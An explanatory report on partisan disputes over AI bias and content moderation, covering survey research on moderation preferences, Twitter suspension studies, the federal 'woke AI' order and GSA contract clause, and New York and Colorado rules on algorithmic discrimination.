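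However, Krugman's argument doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is unbiased. The model took the left's side on the death penalty, higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Experts can inform debates on these issues, but their expertise doesn't determine how much weight to give retribution, equality or freedom from government. An auditor who excused every left-leaning answer as expert consensus would miss cases like these.

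Requiring balance everywhere would be no better. In one of the phrasings in Anthropic's test, the user asks what research supports a given position. Suppose the user asked in one prompt for research showing that vaccines are safe, and in the paired prompt for research showing that they cause autism. An honest model would cite much more evidence in reply to the first, and a grader looking for similar evidence on both sides could mark the pair as uneven. Anthropic's criteria include accuracy for some kinds of task, which may limit the problem, but an auditor still has to decide whether accuracy or symmetry comes first.

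The critic of the Post's test points out that most Republicans cited the evidence against tariffs until Trump made tariffs party policy. An auditor who sets the midpoint by party opinion would now have to penalise a chatbot for citing that evidence, while one who sets it by expert opinion would have to tell the president's supporters that their view doesn't get equal treatment.

Krugman's explanation can be tested because experts don't always side with the left. The economic misconceptions DiGiuseppe and Robison tested included claims in favour of both tax cuts and rent control. If a chatbot leans left only because it follows the experts, it should correct a progressive about rent control as firmly as it corrects a conservative about tax cuts. If it is gentler with the progressive, deference to experts can't be the whole explanation.

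## Is the party divide over content moderation about facts, values or loyalty?

Content moderation means deciding which posts a social media platform removes, labels or shows to fewer people. American conservatives have accused platforms of political bias for years, much as they now accuse chatbots. In surveys, Democrats want platforms to remove far more posts than Republicans do. Most of this difference seems to come from values, meaning how people weigh free speech against harm. Disagreement about facts adds to it on some topics, while loyalty to one's own side has a smaller effect.

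### Separating the three explanations

Suppose a false story says that Joe Biden broke his own mask mandate, and a Republican wants Facebook to leave it up. He may believe the story. He may know it is false but object to platforms deleting falsehoods. Or he may like seeing Biden embarrassed. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, call these explanations the fact gap, the preference gap and party promotion.

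To tell these explanations apart, the researchers surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each person saw two false headlines from a set of 18, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. To reduce disagreement about facts, the researchers included a note saying that independent fact-checkers had established that the headline was false. If loyalty explains the divide, people should be less willing to remove headlines that suit their own party. If values explain it, one party should be more willing than the other to remove both kinds of headline.

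| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Would remove a headline that suits the other party | 75% | 34% |
| Would remove a headline that suits their own party | 64% | 34% |
| Would remove either kind, all participants | 69% | 34% |
| Would remove either kind, if they judged it inaccurate | 76% | 42% |
| Would call removal censorship, if they judged the headline inaccurate | 26% | 59% |

Democrats were 11 points less willing to remove a headline when it helped their own side. Republicans showed no such difference. Loyalty therefore had some effect on Democrats, but it can't explain the 35-point gap between the parties.

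Despite the note about fact-checkers, participants rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and people in both parties were more likely to believe the ones that suited their side. So Appel and colleagues looked separately at people who judged a headline inaccurate. Among them, support for removal was higher in both parties, but the gap between the parties was still 34 points, and Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want the headline removed. Democrats' leniency towards their own side's headlines shrank to 7 points, which suggests that some of what looked like loyalty came from believing the headlines.

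Democrats and Republicans who recognized a headline as false might differ in ways the survey didn't measure, so the researchers also limited the analysis to eight headlines that both parties rated as similarly inaccurate. Democrats were again almost twice as likely as Republicans to want them removed.

The choice of headlines may partly explain the size of the gap. Several were trivial, such as a claim that Melania Trump had her own bedroom on Air Force One. Someone can accept that this is false and still think deleting it is excessive. Participants also could only leave the headline up or remove it, so a Republican who would have preferred a warning label could not choose one.

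The preference gap may also be less fixed than the word "values" suggests. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. Republican leaders have since described moderation as censorship, and their voters may have adopted that view. If so, they would be following a party cue, as in Cohen's welfare experiment, except that they would apply the view to falsehoods that hurt their party as well as those that help it.

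### When misinformation causes harm

More serious falsehoods give a better idea of what people want when something is at stake. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, gave 2,564 Americans 16 invented cases each. The posts denied the result of the 2020 election, the safety of vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. Other details varied at random, including the account's party, its number of followers, whether it had posted such falsehoods before and what harm had followed. Participants decided whether to remove the posts and whether to warn or suspend the account.

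Overall, people chose to remove the posts in most cases, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. Democrats chose removal much more often than Republicans, who were almost evenly split on three of the topics and mostly chose not to remove climate change denial.

The account's party hardly mattered to Democrats or Republicans, who were no more likely to remove posts or suspend accounts from the other side than from their own. They paid more attention to what the account had done. Severe harm, such as a violent demonstration in which five people died, raised the probability of removing the posts by 9 percentage points and of suspending the account by 19, compared with no harm. A repeated offence raised these probabilities by 4 and 17 points.

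This is good evidence that people don't simply punish their opponents, but party loyalty could still lead them to protect claims that help their own side. A claim that the 2020 election was stolen, for example, helps Donald Trump whoever posts it. Appel and colleagues tested that possibility more directly, because half of their headlines helped Democrats and half helped Republicans.

Facts mattered more in this experiment than in theirs. 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the election was stolen, and people with accurate beliefs were much more likely to remove false posts. Kozyreva and colleagues still found a party gap among people with accurate beliefs. Holocaust denial is an especially useful case because only about 5% of people in any party doubted that the Holocaust happened. Majorities in both parties removed posts denying it, but Republicans were still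 less willing to remove them.

When asked directly which mattered more to them, 64% of Republicans chose protecting freedom of expression over preventing disinformation, while 66% of Democrats chose the reverse. On a topic like the 2020 election, differences over facts and differences over values therefore both widen the gap between the parties. If a platform persuaded more Republicans that a claim was false, it would probably gain support for removing it, but the parties would still disagree.

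### Agreement that partisans don't see

People might be more loyal to their own side when a post attacks a group they identify with. Solomon, Hall and colleagues tested this in December 2023, two months after war broke out between Israel and Hamas (*Illusory interparty disagreement*, 2024). Their 3,357 American participants judged posts aimed at Black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people. The posts ranged from criticism through incivility and dehumanising language to incitement.

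Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to remove posts against Black people and Jews than posts against white people. The exception was posts against Palestinians, which Democrats were more likely to remove than posts against white people, while Republicans treated the two alike. Neither party was harsher on posts from the other side, and Republicans were no harsher on college professors than on private citizens. Both parties removed more posts as the language got worse.

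As with misinformation, Democrats and Republicans differed over how much to remove. Democrats were about 10 to 20 points more likely to act against most kinds of post, including those that attacked white people. The agreement Solomon and colleagues found is therefore about priorities. The parties remain far apart on how bad a post must be before it is removed, which platforms must also decide.

Participants then predicted what a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would do. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against white people and underestimated how often they would remove posts against Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts against white people and Jews, but were fairly accurate about posts against Black people and Palestinians.

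These mistakes could make a decision seem less legitimate even when both sides would have made it, because people would be objecting to motives that the other side mostly doesn't have. Suppose a platform removes a post that dehumanises Black people. A Republican might have removed it too, but if he thinks Democrats don't mind attacks on white people, he may conclude that the platform is protecting groups Democrats favour. A Democrat who thinks Republicans mainly want to protect white people may see any request for lighter moderation as a defence of racism.

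Solomon and colleagues accept that some people use free speech as a cover for prejudice. But Republicans were also reluctant to remove posts attacking white people, which suggests they were acting on a general principle. A platform could publish evidence of shared priorities when it announces a rule, though the study didn't test whether correcting people's misperceptions makes them more willing to accept moderation.

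*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, by Munzert and colleagues, did find an effect of loyalty in an experiment with 2,622 people in Germany and the United States. Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech from their own ideological side and more protective of targets on that side. Loyalty may matter more when a post attacks people for their politics than when it spreads a false claim or attacks an ethnic group.

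### Left and right outside the United States

The divide over moderation also exists outside the United States. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling for the punishment of "filthy animals". The post targeted someone whose ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation differed from the attacker's. Participants could choose to leave the post up, label it, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account.

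Across all ten countries, 72% chose removal or suspension and only 7% would have done nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. In eight countries, people on the right were less supportive than people on the left. The difference between the two ends of the left-right scale was about 14 points in France and 24 in Britain. In Slovakia and South Africa, ideology made no detectable difference.

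People who put free speech ahead of protection from harm were less supportive in every country, including those two. This is not very surprising, since the question about free speech is close to the decision itself. But the results show that people in a society can disagree about moderation without dividing into left and right. American party leaders may have sharpened the divide at home, but they are unlikely to have caused the similar one in Germany or Greece.

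Theocharis and colleagues made the post extreme so that people in every country would recognise it as hateful. Reactions to it provide little evidence of how the French or the Germans would treat a misleading claim about an election. They also point out that most of the largest platforms are American companies, so rules that reflect American views on free speech may seem too lenient to users elsewhere.

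### A neutral rule with unequal results

Even if both parties agreed on a rule, it could still affect one of them more. For example, a platform with 1,000 supporters each of party A and party B might suspend anyone who shares ten or more links in a month to sites on a list of unreliable sources. If 40 supporters of party A and 160 of party B do this, the platform suspends 4% of A's supporters and 16% of B's, even though the rule doesn't mention parties and the platform applies it without error.

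To suspend equal numbers from each party, the platform would have to ignore 120 rule-breakers from party B or suspend 120 supporters of party A who had broken no rule. The rule is neutral, but its effects are unequal because more of party B's supporters break it.

Something like this may have happened on Twitter. In *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) describes a study that he and four colleagues published in Nature. They sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

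The researchers also measured how often these people had shared links to low-quality news sites in the month before the election. They used 60 sites that eight professional fact-checkers had rated for trustworthiness. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, there were 970 of these raters, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By their ratings, the median Trump supporter in the sample had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. Trump supporters had also shared more such links when the researchers counted only Republicans' ratings.

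The balanced group gave relatively high ratings to two conservative outlets, the New York Post and the Daily Mail, as well as to the New York Times. It gave its lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News.

Mosleh and his colleagues then simulated a neutral rule under which each low-quality link carried a 1% risk of suspension. According to passages quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, the rule would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters. A large difference in suspensions can therefore arise without any bias in enforcement.

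The actual ratio was higher, about 4.4. The difference doesn't prove bias, since the simulated figure depends on the assumed risk, and Twitter suspended people for other reasons too. The researchers estimated that the Trump supporters' accounts were more likely to be bots, and after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the conspiracy movement QAnon. But Mosleh and his colleagues acknowledge that their study can't rule out bias either.

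An auditor would learn more by comparing users who had done the same thing. If the imaginary platform suspended 95% of party B's rule-breakers but only 70% of party A's, it would be enforcing its rule unfairly. The auditor couldn't detect this from the totals alone, because B's supporters would receive more suspensions even if enforcement were fair.

### Is an equal rule enough?

One reply to conservative complaints is that applying a single rule to everyone is fair, whatever the results. David Rand, one of Mosleh's co-authors, says his point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts. Techdirt, a technology blog scathing about Trump's movement, notes that the two sides have switched their usual roles. Conservatives who normally ask for equal opportunity treat unequal outcomes as proof of bias, while their critics defend the single rule.

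The parties leaned the other way in Mourali and colleagues' experiments, where Republicans mostly chose equal treatment and Democrats equal impact. The cases differ, so this reversal doesn't by itself show that either side chooses whichever principle suits it. A bank refuses an applicant because it predicts a default, whereas a platform suspends a user for past conduct. Someone can consistently want to correct predictions that are unequal across groups and still accept that groups that behave differently are punished at different rates.

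Mosleh and his colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that reducing misinformation is a legitimate goal and that American law doesn't protect political orientation the way it protects race. The argument may satisfy a court, but it is unlikely to persuade conservatives who think platforms use "misinformation" as an excuse to silence people.

That suspicion leads to the opposing reply that whoever defines quality decides the result. Suppose the imaginary platform adds more sites to its list. Another 100 supporters of party A share them often enough to break the rule, but only ten more supporters of party B do. The platform now suspends 14% of A's supporters and 17% of B's. The longer list almost eliminates the gap, though both versions of the rule are neutral as written.

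*Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) includes the Washington Post's version of this objection, which is that fact-checkers might lean liberal or the list of fake news sites might lean conservative. The Republican-only ratings answer the first concern well, but they answer the second less well because the raters could only judge the 60 sites the researchers had chosen. A site's reputation also doesn't establish whether a particular article is true.

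Later evidence avoids both problems. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied posts on X that users had selected. They found that users with differing views agreed in flagging 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. This makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to liberal fact-checkers.

The objection still applies to a platform's choice of which falsehoods to police, and when. Trump's supporters had a motive to share false claims about a stolen election in 2020, because he had lost. Reason suggests that Democrats shared more dubious explanations for their defeat after 2016. A rule about election falsehoods will therefore often affect the losing side more.

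A rule about vaccines can also become partisan without anyone intending it. In one of the replies Jackson collected, David Broniatowski of George Washington University says Facebook's policies removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. Those policies didn't target politics, but vaccine scepticism had become more common on the right. Facebook also seems to have removed some pro-vaccine content, which Broniatowski attributes to flawed enforcement, not political bias.

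### Handing the decision to a machine

Algorithms already remove most of the hate speech that Facebook takes down, according to Kozyreva and colleagues. Language models can now judge posts too, and their judgments can show more loyalty than those of most people in these surveys. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that models given political personas were harsher on attacks against their own side and more lenient towards attacks on their opponents when judging harmful content.

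A platform is unlikely to assign its moderation system a political party on purpose. But the result means that instructions about a model's character can change which side it protects, and a company that checks only overall performance could miss this. The researchers also warn that the tests were simpler than real moderation, where users try to get around the rules.

A model without such loyalty would still need a threshold for removing posts. A low threshold removes more harmless posts, and a high one leaves more harmful posts online. Democrats would probably want a lower threshold than Republicans. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it would not settle how much speech the rules should forbid.

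Platforms could instead leave false posts up and have a chatbot correct them, which might suit people who dislike removal. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) cites preliminary evidence of growing demand for this in both parties. Ordinary fact-checks work about as well on Democrats as on Republicans, but the researchers ask whether this holds when the chatbot seems to favour one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with partisan warnings gives some reason to doubt that it does.

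## Can government rules on AI bias avoid looking partisan?

American governments have written two kinds of rules on AI bias, and each has looked political to the other side. A 2025 federal order targets political slant in the language models that agencies buy. New York City and Colorado have targeted group disparities in software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. After objections, officials dropped the most disputed parts of the federal contract terms and of Colorado's law, but kept disclosure requirements in both.

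### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. It applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only when a federal agency buys them. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
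- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

That last exception makes the order milder than its title. Companies can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such judgments, for instance by sharing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results. On a literal reading, a developer could give its model progressive instructions and still sell it to the government, as long as users could easily see those instructions. The order also directed the budget office to let companies take different approaches and, where practicable, not to require them to disclose a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

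The order's statement of purpose is much more partisan. It describes DEI as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and its three examples are all conservative complaints. The first is Gemini's pictures of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, though the order doesn't name Google. In the second, a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but agreed to do so for other races. In the third, a model objected to misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order gives no example of a slant to the right, although xAI's Grok had praised Hitler in public posts two weeks earlier.

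The order's definition of DEI covers both the suppression of facts about race, which almost anyone would object to, and the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official asks a model why Black applicants receive fewer loans. A truthful answer would discuss the evidence for and against discrimination as one of the causes. But a developer might fear that any mention of systemic racism would count as DEI, and have the model leave it out to protect the company's contract, which would make the answer less complete.

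There is still a reasonable case for a rule of this kind. The government is a customer and can decide what it wants to pay for. Officials may use chatbots to summarise research or draft advice to the public. Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment showed that a slanted chatbot can influence even people who notice the slant. Taxpayers of either party could fairly object if a model that favours the other side drafts an agency's advice. At least as written, the neutrality principle would also apply to a conservative model.

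The order also states that it is not intended to regulate how AI works in the private market. But a company may not want to maintain one model for the government and another for everyone else, so the terms of federal contracts could influence which models the public uses.

### What companies have to hand over

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its instructions in memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. In the memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), repeated the two principles almost word for word but cut "such as DEI" from the second. The word "woke" appears only in the title of the order.

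Agencies must ask every company that sells them a language model for four things:

- its policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish much of this. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can request system prompts, details of the content filters and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which is the method Anthropic uses. Agencies can also ask whether a company has changed its model to comply with another government's rules.

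The memo leaves room for judgment about which principle matters more in a given tool. Truth-seeking, for example, will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. National security systems are exempt. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They can end a contract if a company refuses to correct a violation. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

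The memo doesn't set a passing score on any test or define what counts as an ideological dogma, so each agency has to judge for itself whether a model complies. The memo also doesn't require agencies to publish what they receive, so a sceptical voter can't check their judgment.

### From the March draft to the October clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies buy through, then had to turn the principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion that the budget office had removed. The draft also banned contractors from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, but left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. A company that disclosed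 a slant could have followed the order and still broken its contract.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and asked for comments by 3 August. The revision no longer mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion, but it placed a stricter duty on contractors. They now had to ensure that a model followed the principles, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. The ban on ideological judgments now listed the ways a contractor might introduce them, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

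Developers use the same methods to reduce slant, so a critic could call a correction an ideological judgment as well.

GSA received more than 75 comments by the deadline and revised the text again. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA removed the ban on ideological judgments and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The table compares the three versions.

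| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names diversity, equity and inclusion | Yes | No | No |
| Main duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Must ensure truthfulness and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective |
| Bans partisan or ideological judgments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
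| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model | Reasonable costs | Up to a percentage set for each contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The October clause is in force but not permanent. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own regulations before completing the formal process for changing them. Officials could use the clause in new contracts immediately and had to use it from 19 October. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, GSA also planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large programme of standing contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and turning it into a regulation will require another round of public comment.

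### Can a company comply with "neutral"?

The contractors' main objection was that nobody could tell what the principles required. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, raised this in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It called "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective terms with no testable criteria, and warned that enforcement would vary between contracting officers. It asked for objective criteria or an established evaluation method.

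It also objected to the requirement that a model "must be truthful", because every current model sometimes makes factual errors. Sun Media's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) ("Trump administration fights 'woke AI' bias; tech industry questions whether the rules can work") reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also called perfect accuracy impossible for systems that generate answers by probability. Under the June draft, a contractor that failed to correct a violation after written notice could lose the contract and owe the cost of removing the model. The draft set no deadline for the correction.

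Many contractors don't make the models they sell. A small firm might build a tool on an OpenAI model to answer questions about veterans' benefits. If OpenAI updates the model and its answers become more slanted, the firm may not know why and can't retrain the model. The coalition wanted contractors to be liable only for faults that their own actions caused. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, a data-analysis company that offers other developers' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule completely.

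These companies have an obvious interest in weaker terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish scores for political slant, so developers go too far if they call it untestable. But each company chose its own definition of even-handedness, and the re-run of the Washington Post's test showed how much a result can depend on that choice. The same model could therefore pass a contractor's own test and fail the government's.

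The October clause addresses much of this. A company can meet the "reasonable efforts" standard even when its model makes a mistake, and the cap on costs lets it estimate the risk before bidding. Accuracy is also easier to check than neutrality, at least for questions with a known answer. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the near-disappearance of the principles with "Hallelujah". She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term, though the executive order limited how far GSA could go.

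### The government as judge

Civil liberties groups objected to who would decide. In August, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles.

The March draft shows what worried such groups. It allowed the government to test a model at any time, with its own questions, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. It did not require the government to reveal the questions or the method. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but a company accused of slant then can't show that the test was unfair, and the public can't tell a real finding from a pretext.

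The October clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" but doesn't define the phrase. A conservative official might apply it to a model that mentions systemic racism in an answer about housing, and a progressive official might apply it to one that mentions the biological basis of sex in an answer about sports. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias. But she told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the phrase could be code for refusing to work with companies whose content the government has decided to call ideological.

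Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause gives officials less opportunity for political abuse than the drafts did. He still sees some room for officials to pressure companies, because an administration with a political agenda could interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly.

The power to suspend a model makes that pressure more credible. Both drafts tied suspension to problems the contractor could fix, but the government can now stop using a model at any time. Any customer might want that freedom, and there are good reasons to switch off a faulty system quickly. But a company that wants to keep its contracts still has reason to guess what the current administration would dislike, even though GSA has relaxed contractors' obligations and the clause no longer requires neutrality.

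### "Woke" as a label for Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic shows how loosely politicians can accuse an AI company of political bias. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After Anthropic refused, Trump called it a radical left, "woke" company, according to Sun Media. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the government then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk.

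This dispute was about what a supplier may forbid its customer to do, not about Claude's answers to political questions. A company with conservative views could want the same limits.

Neither court ruling in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon establishes whether Claude leans left. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in September. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel decision under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

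The dispute overlapped with the contract clause. The March draft barred models from refusing government requests on the basis of their suppliers' policies. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* describes this as turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every supplier. GSA removed the "all lawful purposes" provision in June, but the episode may have made the neutrality rules harder to trust. If the government calls a company "woke" for restricting military uses, people who oppose the government have reason to doubt it when it says the company's chatbot is slanted.

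### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is an example of the other kind of rule. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

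The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 30% / 40% = 0.75. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80, or four-fifths, as a sign of possible discrimination. In this example, the tool would reach 0.80 by selecting two more women, since 32% divided by 40% is 0.80. But it would also reach 0.80 if it selected the same number of women and lowered the men's selection rate to 37.5%. A higher ratio therefore doesn't prove that anyone in the disadvantaged group is better off.

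The ratio can also mislead when selection rates are low. Rates of 3% and 4% give 0.75 too, although they differ by only one applicant in a hundred. The calculation also doesn't account for qualifications, so a low ratio could come from a biased tool or from differences between the applicants. An auditor would need more information to tell which.

New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city chose what employers must measure and left them to decide what to do about it. This is a much smaller political commitment than requiring equal results, and it gives the city an answer if conservatives object that a law built around selection rates favours equal impact over equal treatment.

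Few employers seem to have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not all have been breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool has a large enough role in the decision. An employer whose recruiters weigh a score alongside other evidence can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

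Employers also have little incentive to publish. A low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue, while a first violation costs at most $500, so an employer might reasonably think silence is cheaper.

The city did little to change that calculation. New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, which is not surprising, since candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

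### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado tried to go further with Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The act applied to AI systems that had a substantial role in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care and other important matters. Developers and the companies that used their systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

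Companies that used these systems would also have had to assess their effects every year, tell people about the systems, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The act made an exception for using AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Supporters of affirmative action could see this exception as protecting outreach programmes, while opponents could see it as letting companies favour some groups even though the rest of the act forbade them to disadvantage others.

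Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the act when he signed it, and the legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 11 December 2025, the day the budget office issued its memo on neutral AI, Trump signed another executive order, this one against state AI laws he considered burdensome. In it, he singled out Colorado's act, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. The order also created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

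### Does preventing discrimination make a model lie?

The charge is strongest when a developer changes a prediction. If the bank in Mourali and colleagues' loan example raised a woman's estimated probability of repaying from .40 to .55 only to equalise approval rates, and had no reason to think the original estimate was wrong, the new number would be false.

The bank can instead leave the estimate at .40 and approve her by lowering the threshold for a loan to .30. This may have financial or legal drawbacks, but it changes only the decision and doesn't make the algorithm's prediction untrue.

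Sometimes a correction makes a prediction more accurate. Nyarko and colleagues gave their participants an argument about unequal arrests, and if that argument is right, adjusting a bail algorithm for race removes errors. Whether a correction adds or removes error therefore depends on why the groups differ, which a developer has to investigate case by case.

Defenders of the act could add that it required reasonable care, not equal outcomes. But "reasonable care" is vague too. A cautious company might equalise its results because that would be the easiest defence if the state's attorney general investigated. The contractors who objected to the federal principles similarly feared an official applying an unclear standard, although in Colorado the official would have been looking for group disparities instead of ideology.

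### The replacement in Colorado

Colorado's original act never took effect. In April 2026, xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it violated the company's right to free speech. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the act's exception for diversity violated equal protection. In May, the legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189. Polis signed the bill, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

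The new law drops the yearly assessments and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies will still have to tell people when an automated system has a significant role in an important decision, and explain unfavourable results. People will be able to correct wrong information about themselves and ask for a human to review the decision. Ordinary laws against discrimination continue to apply, so a bank still can't legally reject people because of their race. But the new law leaves more of the work of finding discrimination to the people who suffer it.

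Technology companies and Polis had wanted a narrower law for some time, so the lawsuit and the federal order were not the only reasons for the change. The timing makes it hard to tell how much the federal pressure contributed.

### When power changes hands

Each kind of rule starts from one camp's main concern. The federal order defines bias through examples that conservatives had complained about, and Colorado's original act defined it as the harm that civil rights groups work to prevent. Someone who shares both concerns would find gaps in each definition. A chatbot could avoid the order's examples of bias and still give worse answers to people who write in African American English. A hiring tool could have an impact ratio of 1.0 for every race and sex and still mark down applicants who mention a conservative student group.

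Some of the rules are more intrusive than others, though. The federal order sets conditions for selling to the government, and a company can avoid them by giving up federal contracts. Colorado's act would have applied to private companies whether or not they dealt with the state. But the order concerns what a model may say about politics, where government pressure is particularly dangerous. Colorado's act would have covered loan and hiring decisions, which have been subject to discrimination law for decades.

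A new president can quickly reverse a federal rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated algorithmic discrimination as one of the main risks, and Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. The next president could revoke Trump's order just as fast, or keep the October clause and use it differently. The clause allows testing for "bias" and any other factor the government chooses, so a Democratic administration could examine models for racial disparities without changing a word. A Republican who is comfortable with the clause today might consider whether it would still seem fair under that administration.

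Colorado is a partial exception, because Democrats controlled the state's government both when it passed the act and when it replaced it. The act still faced lawsuits and lobbying. Broad support for such rules in polls would not necessarily have protected it either, since supporters may want different corrections.

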